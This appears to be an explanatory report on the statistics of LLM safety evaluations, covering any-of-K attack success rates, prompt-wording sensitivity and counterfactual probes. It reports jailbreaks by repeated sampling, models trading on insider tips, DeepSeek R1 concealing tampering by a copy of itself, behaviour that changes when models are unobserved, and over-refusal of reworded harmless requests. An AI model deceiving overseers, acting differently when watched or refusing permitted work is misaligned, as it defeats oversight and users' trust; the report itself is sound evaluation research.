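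Rounding can change a greedy choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) had a small Qwen model process each text alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared its 32,640 token choices. The top token changed in 62 cases. In all 62, the two highest logits differed by less than 0.05, and only 4.3% of all choices were that close. When the researchers processed the texts alone a second time, nothing changed.

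Even a rate of 62 in 32,640 can matter, because a long response gives many chances for a near tie, and one changed token can alter everything after it. In a separate test on school maths problems, with a less precise number format, 54% of the responses differed somewhere between the two conditions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that calculating with 32-bit numbers removes nearly all of this variation but uses about twice as much memory as the usual 16-bit formats.

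Rounding also affects runs at higher temperatures by slightly changing the probabilities the decoder samples from. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that rounding noticeably changed token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and had much less effect on those near 0 or 1. This roughly fits the logistic curve, on which the same small shift in log-odds moves a probability of 50% about 25 times as far as a probability of 1%.

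### At least once in K runs

Repeating a prompt raises the chance of seeing a rare behaviour at least once. If every run is independent and has the same p, the chance of no failures in K runs is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^K

As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a prompt with a 1% chance of failing on each run has a 60% chance of failing at least once in 90 runs. The model and the prompt are the same in every run.

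Evaluators can measure two different rates on a whole test set. The one-shot rate is the share of prompts that produce the behaviour when each is run once, and its expected value is the average of p over the prompts. The any-of-K rate is the share that produce it at least once in K runs. Published attack success rates include both kinds, often under the same name.

The any-of-K rate depends on how p varies from prompt to prompt, as well as on its average. Suppose one model has a p of 5% on every prompt, while another always fails on 5% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Both have a one-shot rate of 5%. In 50 runs per prompt, the first model will fail at least once on 92% of prompts, and the second on 5%.

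For any average of p, the expected any-of-K rate is lowest when p is always zero or one, where it equals that average, and highest when every prompt has the same p, where it equals 1 − (1 − average)^K. With a one-shot rate of 5% and 50 runs, the any-of-K rate can be anywhere from 5% to 92%.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each, then ran each prompt another 150 times.

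| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The share of unsafe responses barely changed, while the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. If every prompt had given Qwen the same p of 7.5%, about 1,840 of them would have failed at least once in five runs and nearly all 5,694 in 150. In fact, nearly three quarters never failed in 150 runs. Qwen is therefore much closer to the all-or-nothing model than to the uniform one, although several hundred prompts had a p high enough to produce a failure in 150 runs but low enough to produce none in five. The researchers used a temperature of 0.2, which pushes probabilities towards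 0 and 1, so the same prompts would probably show a less extreme split at a temperature of 1.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this kind of spread with a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. A Beta distribution fitted to Qwen's results from five runs predicts about 1,450 failing prompts in 150 runs, close to the actual 1,554.

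The spread also determines how an evaluator should divide a fixed number of runs. With M randomly chosen prompts and K runs of each, the variance of the estimated one-shot rate is

(variance of p + average of p(1 − p) / K) / M

Adding prompts reduces the whole variance of the estimate, whereas rerunning the same prompts reduces only the part divided by K. An evaluator who can do 1,000 runs and wants the one-shot rate should therefore run 1,000 prompts once each rather than 100 prompts ten times each. But distinguishing prompts with a small p from prompts with a p of zero requires running each prompt repeatedly.

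### A change in counting that looks like a stronger attack

Chouldechova and colleagues examined how much repetition had contributed to a published result. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 89% for an attack that drew 392 responses per request and 31% for an attack that drew one, and concluded that the first attack was more effective. But if a plain request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each run, 392 runs will produce at least one harmful answer 98% of the time.

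To separate the effect of the sampling settings from the effect of the number of responses, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful requests under each of the study's 49 settings, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random.

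The researchers attribute this to the spread of p. At higher temperatures, p fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others. The formula m/T shows how this can leave the average almost unchanged. Suppose that at T = 1, 20 of 100 requests have a margin of 4 and the other 80 have a margin of −8.

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p for the 20 requests past the boundary | 98% | 88% |
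| p for the 80 requests below it | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| One-shot rate | 20% | 19% |
| Any-of-49 rate | 21% | 67% |

Doubling the temperature slightly lowers the one-shot rate and triples the any-of-49 rate. An evaluator who reported only the any-of-49 rate might conclude that the model had become three times as likely to comply, even though the average response was a little safer.

This account doesn't cover every model tested. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature, so some of the increase was a real change in how often the model complied.

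Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model and requests, also with about 50 attempts per request, the best method scored 88% and many others scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. The result shows that a jailbreak with a high any-of-50 rate may add little to sending the plain request 50 times. It doesn't show that the model was very dangerous, since the requests include the question about adult dating apps.

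Nguyen and colleagues found a similar jump at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B. When they sampled one response per request, none succeeded. When they sampled 100 per request, half of the requests produced at least one success, according to a judge that looked for specific and convincing answers. A cruder judge that only checked for common refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes. Sampling more responses gives the model more chances to comply, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

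The two results under the stricter judge are compatible. If 25 of the 50 requests each had a 2% chance of succeeding on each run and the rest had no chance, running every request once would produce no successes 60% of the time. Running every request 100 times would produce at least one success for about 22 of the 25 vulnerable requests.

The Llama 2 models date from 2023, and their rates don't show what current models do, but the arithmetic applies to any model with random decoding. The one-shot rate is the relevant figure for a user who asks once. If someone can keep asking until the model complies, their chance of success is closer to the any-of-K rate. That rate therefore matters for judging misuse, provided K reflects how many attempts the person could realistically make.

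### What one failure says about p

Suppose a tester picks a prompt in advance, runs it once and sees a failure. If p were below 5%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at least 5%. This lower bound is small, but much more informative than "above zero".

A tester who runs many prompts and then picks one that failed can't use the same limit, since the failure may be a fluke. Without knowing more about the pool of prompts, the tester can conclude only that p is above zero.

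Knowing how p varies across the pool helps estimate it for a prompt that has failed. Of the 771 prompts on which Qwen failed in the first five runs, 764 failed again at least once in the separate 150 runs. For Gemma, it was 76 of 84. This rules out an extremely small p for most of these prompts, but p could still be modest, since a prompt with a p of 2% has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150 runs. Based on the curve fitted to Qwen's results, a prompt that failed once would fail on its next run about two thirds of the time. This estimate depends on the shape of the curve and applies only to that model, benchmark and temperature.

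A tester who reruns a prompt should not count the original failure. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for p after various results.

| Reruns | Failures | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 10 | 5 | 19% to 81% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 47% to 53% |

The intervals are widest near the boundary when measured in percentage points, but narrowest there when measured on the scale of the margin. Fifty failures in 100 reruns place the margin between −0.4 and 0.4, while one failure in 100 places it anywhere from about −8.3 to −2.9. A hundred reruns will therefore confirm that a prompt is near the boundary, but they give only a rough estimate of how far a rarely failing prompt is from it.

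Broadwater found that estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That number of runs suits an average over many prompts, where the errors on individual prompts partly cancel out. For a single prompt on the boundary, an estimate from 50 runs is still uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

Fewer runs are enough if the tester only needs to know which side of the boundary a prompt is on. When p is 90%, the majority of three runs gives the right answer 97% of the time, but when p is 55%, it takes about 270 runs to be right 95% of the time.

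## How small changes of wording move a model across the boundary

Two people who want the same thing from a model rarely type the same words. Each wording has its own p, so a rewording that keeps the meaning can change how often the model misbehaves. The logistic curve is steep only near the decision boundary, so that is where a rewording can turn a model that usually refuses into one that usually complies.

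### How a rewording shifts the margin

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the reason wording matters at all in small open models with up to 4 billion parameters. A model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, and each of its layers transforms that list before the last one produces the token probabilities. For two prompts with the same meaning, let Δh be the difference between their lists at some layer. Let g be the gradient, which measures how fast the log-probability of a given next token changes as the list changes. To a first approximation, the two prompts' log-probabilities for that token differ by at most

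|g| × |Δh|

Liu and Chu trained an image classifier for comparison, and it mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together from layer to layer. The language models instead moved prompts with the same meaning further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the size of Δh grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. When the researchers forced Δh to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording. A high upper limit means that the actual difference could be large, not that it is.

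Suppose harmless rewordings move the margin up or down by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Margin of the original wording | p | p after a shift of −1 or +1 | Chance that a rewording crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 18% or 62% | 31% |
| −2 | 12% | 4.7% or 27% | 2.3% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.7% or 4.7% | 0.003% |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.01% or 0.09% | practically zero |

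For a negative margin m and shifts with standard deviation s, the last column is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The chance of crossing therefore depends on how large the margin is relative to the shifts. A prompt with a margin of −4 almost never crosses when s is 1, but when s is 4 it crosses in 16% of rewordings.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this pattern in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, though on multiple-choice questions rather than harmful requests. They dropped apostrophes, removed accents or added typing errors in 3,360 French questions. They read the probability of each answer straight from six models, so random sampling played no part. The heavier edits lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. They then took the questions each model had originally answered correctly and sorted them by the gap in probability between its two most likely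 answers. The quarter with the smallest gaps contained 63% to 97% of the answers that the edits turned from right to wrong, depending on the model and the strength of the edits. For Qwen3-8B, the heavier edits made about 16% of the answers in that quarter wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of the rest.

### One insider-trading scenario in 36 rewordings

The best-known demonstration of sensitivity to wording in a test of misbehavior is the Aithos Foundation's *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (2025), in which Henselmans and Prinzhorn rewrote a scenario that Scheurer and colleagues had published in 2023. The model plays a trading agent at a firm facing bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and adds that management would be unhappy to learn of insider trading. The model breaks the rule if it trades on the tip.

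The 36 rewordings changed names, punctuation, formatting or sentence structure, or rewrote the whole scenario. Henselmans and Prinzhorn ran each version 300 times on seven models at a temperature of 0.7. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the company's name alone changed the result.

| Company name | Runs with a violation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Meridian Partners | 43% | −0.3 |
| Granite Capital | 53% | 0.1 |
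| WhiteStone Inc (original) | 77% | 1.2 |
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88% | 2.0 |

Changing the name from Meridian to Phoenix raises the margin by 2.3, which multiplies the odds of a violation by ten. Sampling error can't explain this, since 300 runs are enough to estimate a rate of 43% to within about 6 percentage points. The margins for the four names have a standard deviation of about 1, the value assumed in the table of shifts above.

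The choice of name also adds far more uncertainty than sampling. The four rates have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, while the standard error of a single rate is below 3. An evaluator who runs the scenario 300 times with one name therefore gets a precise rate for that name but a poor estimate of the rate for the scenario in general.

GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed at or near zero under every wording. They are clearly further from the boundary on this scenario, but the names may move their margins just as much. For a model at a margin of −8, a shift of 2.3 raises p from 0.03% to 0.3%. In 300 runs, the expected number of violations rises from 0.1 to 1, so most such tests would miss the change. And 300 runs with no violations set only a loose upper limit on p.

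The test settings made small effects even harder to see. The decoder ignored the least likely tokens once the others accounted for 95% of the probability. If a single token decided whether the model traded, any probability of trading below 5% would have shown up as exactly zero.

Across all 36 rewordings, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 each had a lowest rate of about 0% and a highest rate between 70% and 88%. These swings are much larger than the effect of a company name. A fall from 88% to 1% lowers the margin by 6.6 and divides the odds by more than 700. Changes to wording and sentence structure had the largest effects, which is unsurprising because they also changed the most words.

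Some of the rewrites may have changed the meaning as well as the wording. In the original, the colleague promises that the stock "will skyrocket", while in one full rewrite it "should jump significantly". A human trader might find the second tip less tempting, and a model that responds to this difference isn't responding to style alone.

### Why the published wording did worst

All four models that broke the rule did so more often on the original scenario than on the average rewording. Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, followed this up with 200 new versions. Fifty were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran each version 100 times on older and newer models.

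Llama 3.3 broke the rule in more than 85% of runs on the published wording and in about 1% on the much shorter versions. On versions as long as the published wording or longer, it broke the rule at high but very uneven rates. Qwen 3 broke it in about 31% of runs on the published wording and at similar rates on versions of about the same length. It almost never broke it on much shorter or much longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 never broke it.

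Henselmans and Libert suspect that the published prompt got into the newer models' training data and left a blind spot around that wording. This is surprising, because one might expect a developer to use a known test to train the behaviour away. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, the Aithos Foundation's longer account of the same experiment, also gives evidence against this as a complete explanation: several older models did worst around the published length too, including models trained before the prompt came out. It suggests that the original combination of length, structure and framing may itself make violations more likely.

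Researchers who want to demonstrate a behaviour tend to settle on a wording that produces it, so we can expect the rate to fall back towards the average when someone else rewords the scenario. The same thing happens when a tester reruns a prompt that produced a behaviour by luck. Here the luck is in the choice of words, so running the original prompt more times won't remove it.

An evaluator could distinguish selection from leaked training data by writing a new scenario, keeping the wording on which an older model fails most, and never publishing it. If newer models also do worst on that wording, leakage can't be the cause. Length also complicates the comparison, because a version much shorter than the original can hardly keep every detail of the pressure on the trader.

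### Most refusals survive rewording

The Aithos tests covered one scenario in depth, while *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) made a few changes to many prompts. Heverin collected requests for material such as ransomware notes, malware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). GPT-4o had refused 65 of them and GPT-4.1 had refused 66. Heverin then sent each model 25 variations of every request it had refused and read the replies, counting a reply as an "escape" if it gave some or all of the harmful material.

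Heverin stresses that about 30% of the prompts had at least one escape, although only about 5% of the variations produced one. But if every variation of every prompt had the same chance of an escape, the share of prompts would have been even higher. By the formula for at least one failure in K runs, 67% of GPT-4o's prompts would have had at least one escape in 25 variations.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
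|---|---|---|
| Variations that produced an escape | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Prompts with at least one escape, if evenly spread | 67% | 74% |
| Prompts with at least one escape, observed | 28% | 32% |

The escapes therefore cluster in a minority of prompts. All 71 of GPT-4o's escapes came from 18 of its 65 prompts, an average of about four in 25 for each of the 18. This is the pattern to expect if a few requests lay near the boundary and most lay well away from it.

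The type of request made a large difference. GPT-4.1 gave way on 24% of the variations that asked for ransomware text, 9% of those that asked for keylogger code and none of those that asked for malware code. The style of the variation had only a weak effect. Heverin writes that a few fragile prompts did not drive the differences between types, because the differences survived a statistical correction for the repeated use of each prompt. But such a correction adjusts the error bars for clustering, so it doesn't show that the cases where the model gave way were spread across many prompts.

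Not every escape is a failure. Two of the five kinds of variation made the request milder, by adding a limit such as "high-level" or "non-operational", or by asking for concepts instead of a procedure. A model that refuses to write a ransomware note but agrees to describe in general terms what such notes contain may be drawing the line where its developer wants it. A starting prompt also needed only one refusal to qualify, so a few may have been close calls that would have produced an escape on a rerun with the same wording.

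In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in a larger test. They gave five models 370 harmful requests at temperature zero, each in a standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. When they sent the standard wording to two of the models five times, no request went from a safe reply to an unsafe one, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between wordings in those models.

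Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe reply in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other wording. The failures again overlapped heavily. If each wording had failed independently, 26% to 58% of the requests would have failed in at least one of the five wordings, but only 12% to 28% did. No wording was the most dangerous for every model, and most of the statistically reliable effects were reductions in harm. Part of that reduction came from rewording that changed what was being requested, since a judge found that only 82% of the indirect questions kept the original intent.

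Zhou and colleagues also reworded 250 harmless requests, and the models newly refused 6% to 18% of them. The sizes of the two effects are hard to compare because the harmless requests weren't matched to the harmful ones. But the flips went in both directions, as they would if rewording shifted the margin at random. If rewording only weakened a model's safeguards, the model would not refuse more harmless requests.

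### A wider test with mostly null results

In a five-day project in 2026, trainees on an AI safety course tried a broader mixture of prompt changes on 14 models. They used three tests of misaligned behaviour, covering dishonesty, attempts to persuade people, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Another model wrote 26 variations of each prompt, with changes ranging from typing errors and formatting to tone and framing. The trainees expected deeper changes to have larger effects and more capable models to be less affected.

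They found no clear trend of either kind. But presenting a prompt as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that relationship. In the sycophancy test, almost every model's scores varied more between wordings than between reruns of the same wording. The other two tests showed weaker signs of this.

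Null results like these have two possible explanations. Many of the models' scores were close to 0 or 1, where the logistic curve is flat and a shift in the margin would hardly change the score. The project was also small, with seven starting prompts and four runs of each variation. For a prompt on the boundary, a rate measured from four runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points. So the test had little power to detect an effect near the boundary, where the effect would be large, and even less power far from it.

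### Does sensitivity mean that a model has no stable values?

Henselmans and Prinzhorn conclude that if a comma or a company name can flip a model's ethical stance, "it hasn't learned a moral rule", only a pattern of response. On this view, anyone who understood the law against insider trading would give the same answer at Meridian Partners as at Phoenix Asset Management, because the law is the same at both.

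The competing interpretation is that wording decides the outcome only when other considerations are almost balanced. The scenario sets the firm's survival against the law. A model might weigh the two consistently and still find them nearly equal, so that a small change of wording changes its decision. The same model might refuse to help with a poisoning however the request was worded.

The second reading explains why the effect of a company name is visible, but not why the name has any effect, let alone a tenfold one. It also fits poorly with the largest swings, since a rewording that moves the margin by 6.6 could reverse the behaviour of a model that had seemed far from the boundary. A model being close to even on whether to commit a crime is itself bad news for its developer. The first reading generalises from a single scenario, which researchers use because models misbehave in it.

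Tests on larger sets of scenarios mostly favour the second reading. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports 129,156 verdicts by four models on everyday moral conflicts. Superficial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, while rerunning the models without edits changed 4% to 13%. The changes clustered in ambiguous cases, and edits flipped a model's verdict more often in cases where its reruns were less consistent. One of the four models was DeepSeek V3, the predecessor of a model whose behaviour varied widely in the insider-trading scenario.

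*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that the decisions of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in medical dilemmas depended far more on the ethical content than on the wording. The researchers reworded the phrases that carried the ethical content, replacing from 20% to all of their words. On average, fewer than 9% of decisions then departed from the model's usual choice, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% when the dilemmas were rerun unchanged. The rate rose sharply when the researchers reversed the ethical content instead.

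Two smaller checks support the same conclusion. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change in four models' choices across 262 reworded dilemmas about whether to attend first to a living being or an object. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs, though ten pairs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

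How often rewording a prompt changes a model's response depends heavily on which prompts are tested. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts that includes only rewordings given middling scores by automatic safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to study the boundary, but if a model often switched between answering and refusing on these prompts, that would be weak evidence that it does the same on ordinary ones.

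Verdicts that hold up under paraphrase can still change under other kinds of rewording. In the study of everyday conflicts, retelling a story from another person's point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns that a model can pass tests of paraphrase and formatting while its moral stance still depends on whether a proposal is worded positively or negatively. Most robustness tests don't compare the positive and negative wordings directly.

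### Data that would separate the two readings

Which reading is right depends on two quantities. Let a be the standard deviation of the margin across scenarios, and b its standard deviation across wordings of the same scenario. If b is small compared with a, wording matters only in close cases and the second reading is right. If b is as large as a, wording matters as much as the scenario's content, and it makes little sense to say the model has stable values.

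The comparison gives a concrete prediction. Suppose both kinds of variation follow bell curves and the average scenario lies on the boundary. The chance that two wordings of one scenario fall on opposite sides of it is then

arccos(a² / (a² + b²)) / π

with the angle in radians. If a is 5 and b is 1, two wordings disagree 9% of the time. If both are 5, they disagree 33% of the time, not far short of the 50% that would result if the scenario made no difference.

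To estimate a and b, an evaluator would choose scenarios in advance, from clear-cut to finely balanced, and write perhaps 20 rewordings of each. People who don't know the results should check that the rewordings keep the facts and temptations the same. Rerunning identical prompts would show how much of the variation is sampling noise. In scenarios where a model never misbehaves, ordinary runs would return only zeros, so the evaluator would have to estimate the margins from token probabilities, as in Yu and colleagues' test.

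The medical study comes closest to this design. It covers many cases, rewords them to different degrees, reruns them unchanged, and changes their content for comparison. Its results suggest that b is small relative to a for three recent models in one field. For Llama 3.3, b is about 1 for a change of company name and probably larger for a rewrite of the whole scenario, but a single scenario isn't enough to estimate a.

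## What a single-change comparison shows near the boundary

Researchers also edit prompts to find out why a model behaved as it did. They change one feature of the scenario, keep everything else the same and check whether the behaviour changes. This test is called a counterfactual probe. How much it can reveal depends on how far the original scenario was from the decision boundary.

### From a changed feature to a reason

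Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, used a counterfactual probe to explain a case of deception. They gave DeepSeek R1 an easy maths test and a note that appeared to come from an earlier copy of R1. According to the note, the earlier copy had replaced hard questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then filled in a form that asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and it answered no in 46.9% of runs.

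R1's written reasoning often mentioned that R1 and the author of the note were the same model, which suggested a motive. To test this, the researchers changed the culprit to a whistleblowing developer. R1 then hid the tampering in only 7.4% of runs, while the same edit cut other models' rates by half at most. The researchers concluded that R1 had deceived them largely to stay consistent with its earlier self.

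The experiment shows that the culprit's identity made a difference in this scenario. It doesn't establish that the identity was the model's reason, because R1 started almost exactly on the boundary, at a margin of −0.1, where a shift of 1 in either direction would have moved its rate to about 25% or 71%.

Changing the culprit lowered R1's margin by 2.4. In the insider-trading scenario, changing the company name moved Llama 3.3's margin by 2.3. Researchers therefore need to know how far neutral edits to the same note would have moved R1's margin. The comparison doesn't show that R1's motive wasn't real, because the models and scenarios differ.

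### Decisive features and important ones

Suppose a committee of nine passes a motion by five votes to four. Any of the five could have blocked it by voting the other way, so someone who changed one vote at a time would find five explanations for the result. If the motion had passed by nine votes to none, they would find no explanation, because no single vote would change the result, even though every member supported the motion.

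Counterfactual probes can mislead in both ways. Suppose a trivial edit adds 0.5 to any scenario's margin and an important edit adds 3.

| Original margin | Edit | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Trivial | 44% | 56% |
| −0.25 | Important | 44% | 94% |
| −9 | Trivial | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| −9 | Important | 0.01% | 0.25% |

Near the boundary, both edits change what the model usually does, so a researcher who uses greedy decoding, or who looks only at the more common outcome, can't tell the two edits apart. At a margin of −9, a hundred runs of each version would probably produce no misbehavior, and the researcher might conclude that neither feature matters.

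A long series of null results can therefore be hard to interpret. The experiments in *scheming evals mislead in both directions* measured whether models took an action when they believed nobody was watching but held back when they believed someone was. They varied the scenario, the framing of the model's goal, the amount of reasoning and whether the reasoning was visible. The gap between the two conditions stayed within a couple of points of zero almost everywhere. Perhaps none of these features affects the models' behaviour, or perhaps the scenarios were too far from the boundary for an effect to show.

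### Odds ratios

Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the odds ratio, the factor by which an edit multiplies the odds of the behaviour. An edit that adds a fixed amount to the margin has the same odds ratio whatever the scenario's starting margin.

In *Propensity Inference*, a large study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) recommend odds ratios for this reason. They point out that a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, although the first is a much larger relative change. The first multiplies the odds by 5.2 and the second by less than 1.2. An odds ratio of 2 describes both a rise from 33% to 50% and a rise from 96% to 98%.

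Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of rates, which they approximate well only when the behaviour is rare. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study for general readers, includes a note that equates an odds ratio of 1.5 with a rate about 1.5 times as high.

| p before | p after an odds ratio of 1.5 | Times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.49 |
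| 10% | 14% | 1.43 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.20 |
| 90% | 93% | 1.03 |

The approximation often fails in AISI's own data, where the rates for particular models and scenarios ran from zero to 99%.

Pooling prompts can also hide an effect. Suppose half the prompts have a margin of −4 and the other half a margin of 4, and an edit adds 1 to every margin. The odds on each prompt rise by a factor of 2.7, but the overall rate rises only from 50% to 52%, an odds ratio of 1.08. Järviniemi and colleagues avoid much of this problem by giving each combination of model and scenario its own baseline.

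More fundamentally, a single-change comparison is limited because a feature's effect on the margin may depend on the rest of the prompt. Singh and colleagues had the model Kimi K2.5 improve a company's email to investors. One of the company's files showed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed the problem to the investors in 65% of runs. The researchers then moved the client to Sweden, both in the original scenario and after removing several other reasons to disclose.

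| Version of the scenario | Myanmar | Sweden | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 59% | 1.3 |
| Several other reasons removed | 18% | 13% | 1.5 |
| Those reasons and a cue about misrepresentation removed | 19% | 3% | 7.6 |

Distance from the boundary can't explain this pattern, because the last two versions start at almost the same rate. Singh and colleagues suggest that Kimi had another reason to disclose while the prompt still hinted that the company was misleading people. No single odds ratio describes the country's effect on Kimi's disclosure rate. If the country had divided the odds by 7.6 in the original scenario too, disclosure would have fallen to about 20% instead of 59%.

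### What economists learned from paired applicants

Economists ran into a related problem when they tested employers for discrimination. In an audit study, researchers send pairs of trained applicants, matched as closely as possible except for race, to apply for the same jobs. A correspondence study instead uses written applications, which researchers can make identical apart from a name or another sign of group membership. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) applied this design to a language model across 70 kinds of decision.

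In *Detecting Discrimination*, Heckman (1998) reviewed audits from three American cities. In Washington, employers hired only the white applicant in 19.1% of audits and only the black applicant in 5.8%. The gap was smaller in Chicago and went the other way in Denver. Employers treated both applicants alike in 75% to 87% of audits, depending on the city, and Heckman took this as evidence against pervasive discrimination. But in most of those audits neither applicant got the job. Whether or not an employer was biased, it would reject two applicants who were both far below its standard, so such pairs can't reveal much about bias.

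Heckman also made a more fundamental criticism, which he and Siegelman had first published in 1993. Suppose an employer hires anyone whose expected productivity reaches a threshold c. The researchers give both applicants the same qualifications, worth q. Each applicant also has qualities that the researchers don't control. These average zero in both groups but have a standard deviation s that may differ between them. If they follow a bell curve, the chance of being hired is

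Φ((q − c) / s)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The difference q − c is the average margin by which applicants pass or miss the threshold. It is the same for both groups, and the employer applies the same threshold to both.

| Average margin, q − c | Hired, spread of 1 | Hired, spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 16% |
| −1 | 16% | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 69% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% |

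When an applicant's qualifications on paper fall one unit below the threshold, the applicant needs unusually good hidden qualities to get the job. These are more common in the group whose hidden qualities vary more. When the qualifications are one unit above the threshold, an applicant is rejected only for unusually bad hidden qualities, which are also more common in that group. Which group is hired more often therefore depends on how strong the researchers made the applications. Heckman wrote that an audit can show discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does.

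Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) proposed a correction that requires researchers to send applications of varying quality. In the example above, raising the average margin from −1 to 1 moves the first group from one standard deviation below the threshold to one above it, but moves the second group only from half a standard deviation below to half a standard deviation above. From this difference, the researcher can infer that the second group's spread is twice as large. After adjusting for the difference in spread, the researcher finds that both groups face the same threshold.

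The correction assumes that a qualification raises expected productivity by the same amount in both groups. If employers gave black applicants less credit for a degree, researchers using the method could mistake that for a wider spread. Researchers who vary several qualifications can partly check this assumption, because a difference in spread should weaken the effect of every qualification by the same factor.

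Neumark applied the method to a well-known American study in which the callback rate was about 3 percentage points lower for applicants with black-sounding names. The corrected estimates of discrimination were 5 to 9 points. A wider spread among the black applicants appeared to have reduced the measured gap, although the difference in spread was not statistically significant.

In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) then reanalysed ten studies that had varied applicants' qualifications or other relevant characteristics. The evidence of discrimination remained in the housing studies. In the job studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of the lost significance may reflect lower precision, since in Neumark's analysis the correction raised the standard error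 from about 0.6 points to about 4.

### Comparing two models

The same arithmetic applies when evaluators compare language models. Suppose two models have the same average margin across a family of scenarios, but the standard deviation of the margins is 1 for the first model and 2 for the second. On a mild version of the test, with an average margin of −1, the first model is past the boundary in 16% of scenarios and the second in 31%. The evaluators then add pressure until the average margin is 1. The first model is now past the boundary in 84% of scenarios and the second in 69%, so the first looks safer on the mild test but more dangerous under pressure.

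Each result correctly describes the test that produced it, but neither ranking should be treated as a general fact about the models. Evaluators who strengthen a scenario until misbehavior appears also choose, perhaps without realising it, which model will look worse.

The difference between two conditions can reverse in the same way. For example, a confusing instruction might make a model's margins vary more without changing their average. It would then make misbehavior more frequent in scenarios where it is rare and less frequent where it is common.

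Evaluators can make a better comparison, based on Neumark's correction, by testing each model at several levels of pressure. They can then compare how much pressure each model needs to reach the boundary and how sharply its behaviour changes there. This works only if the added pressure has the same underlying effect on both models, which may not be true. For example, a threat to replace the model might strongly affect one and hardly affect the other.

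### AISI's test of twelve factors

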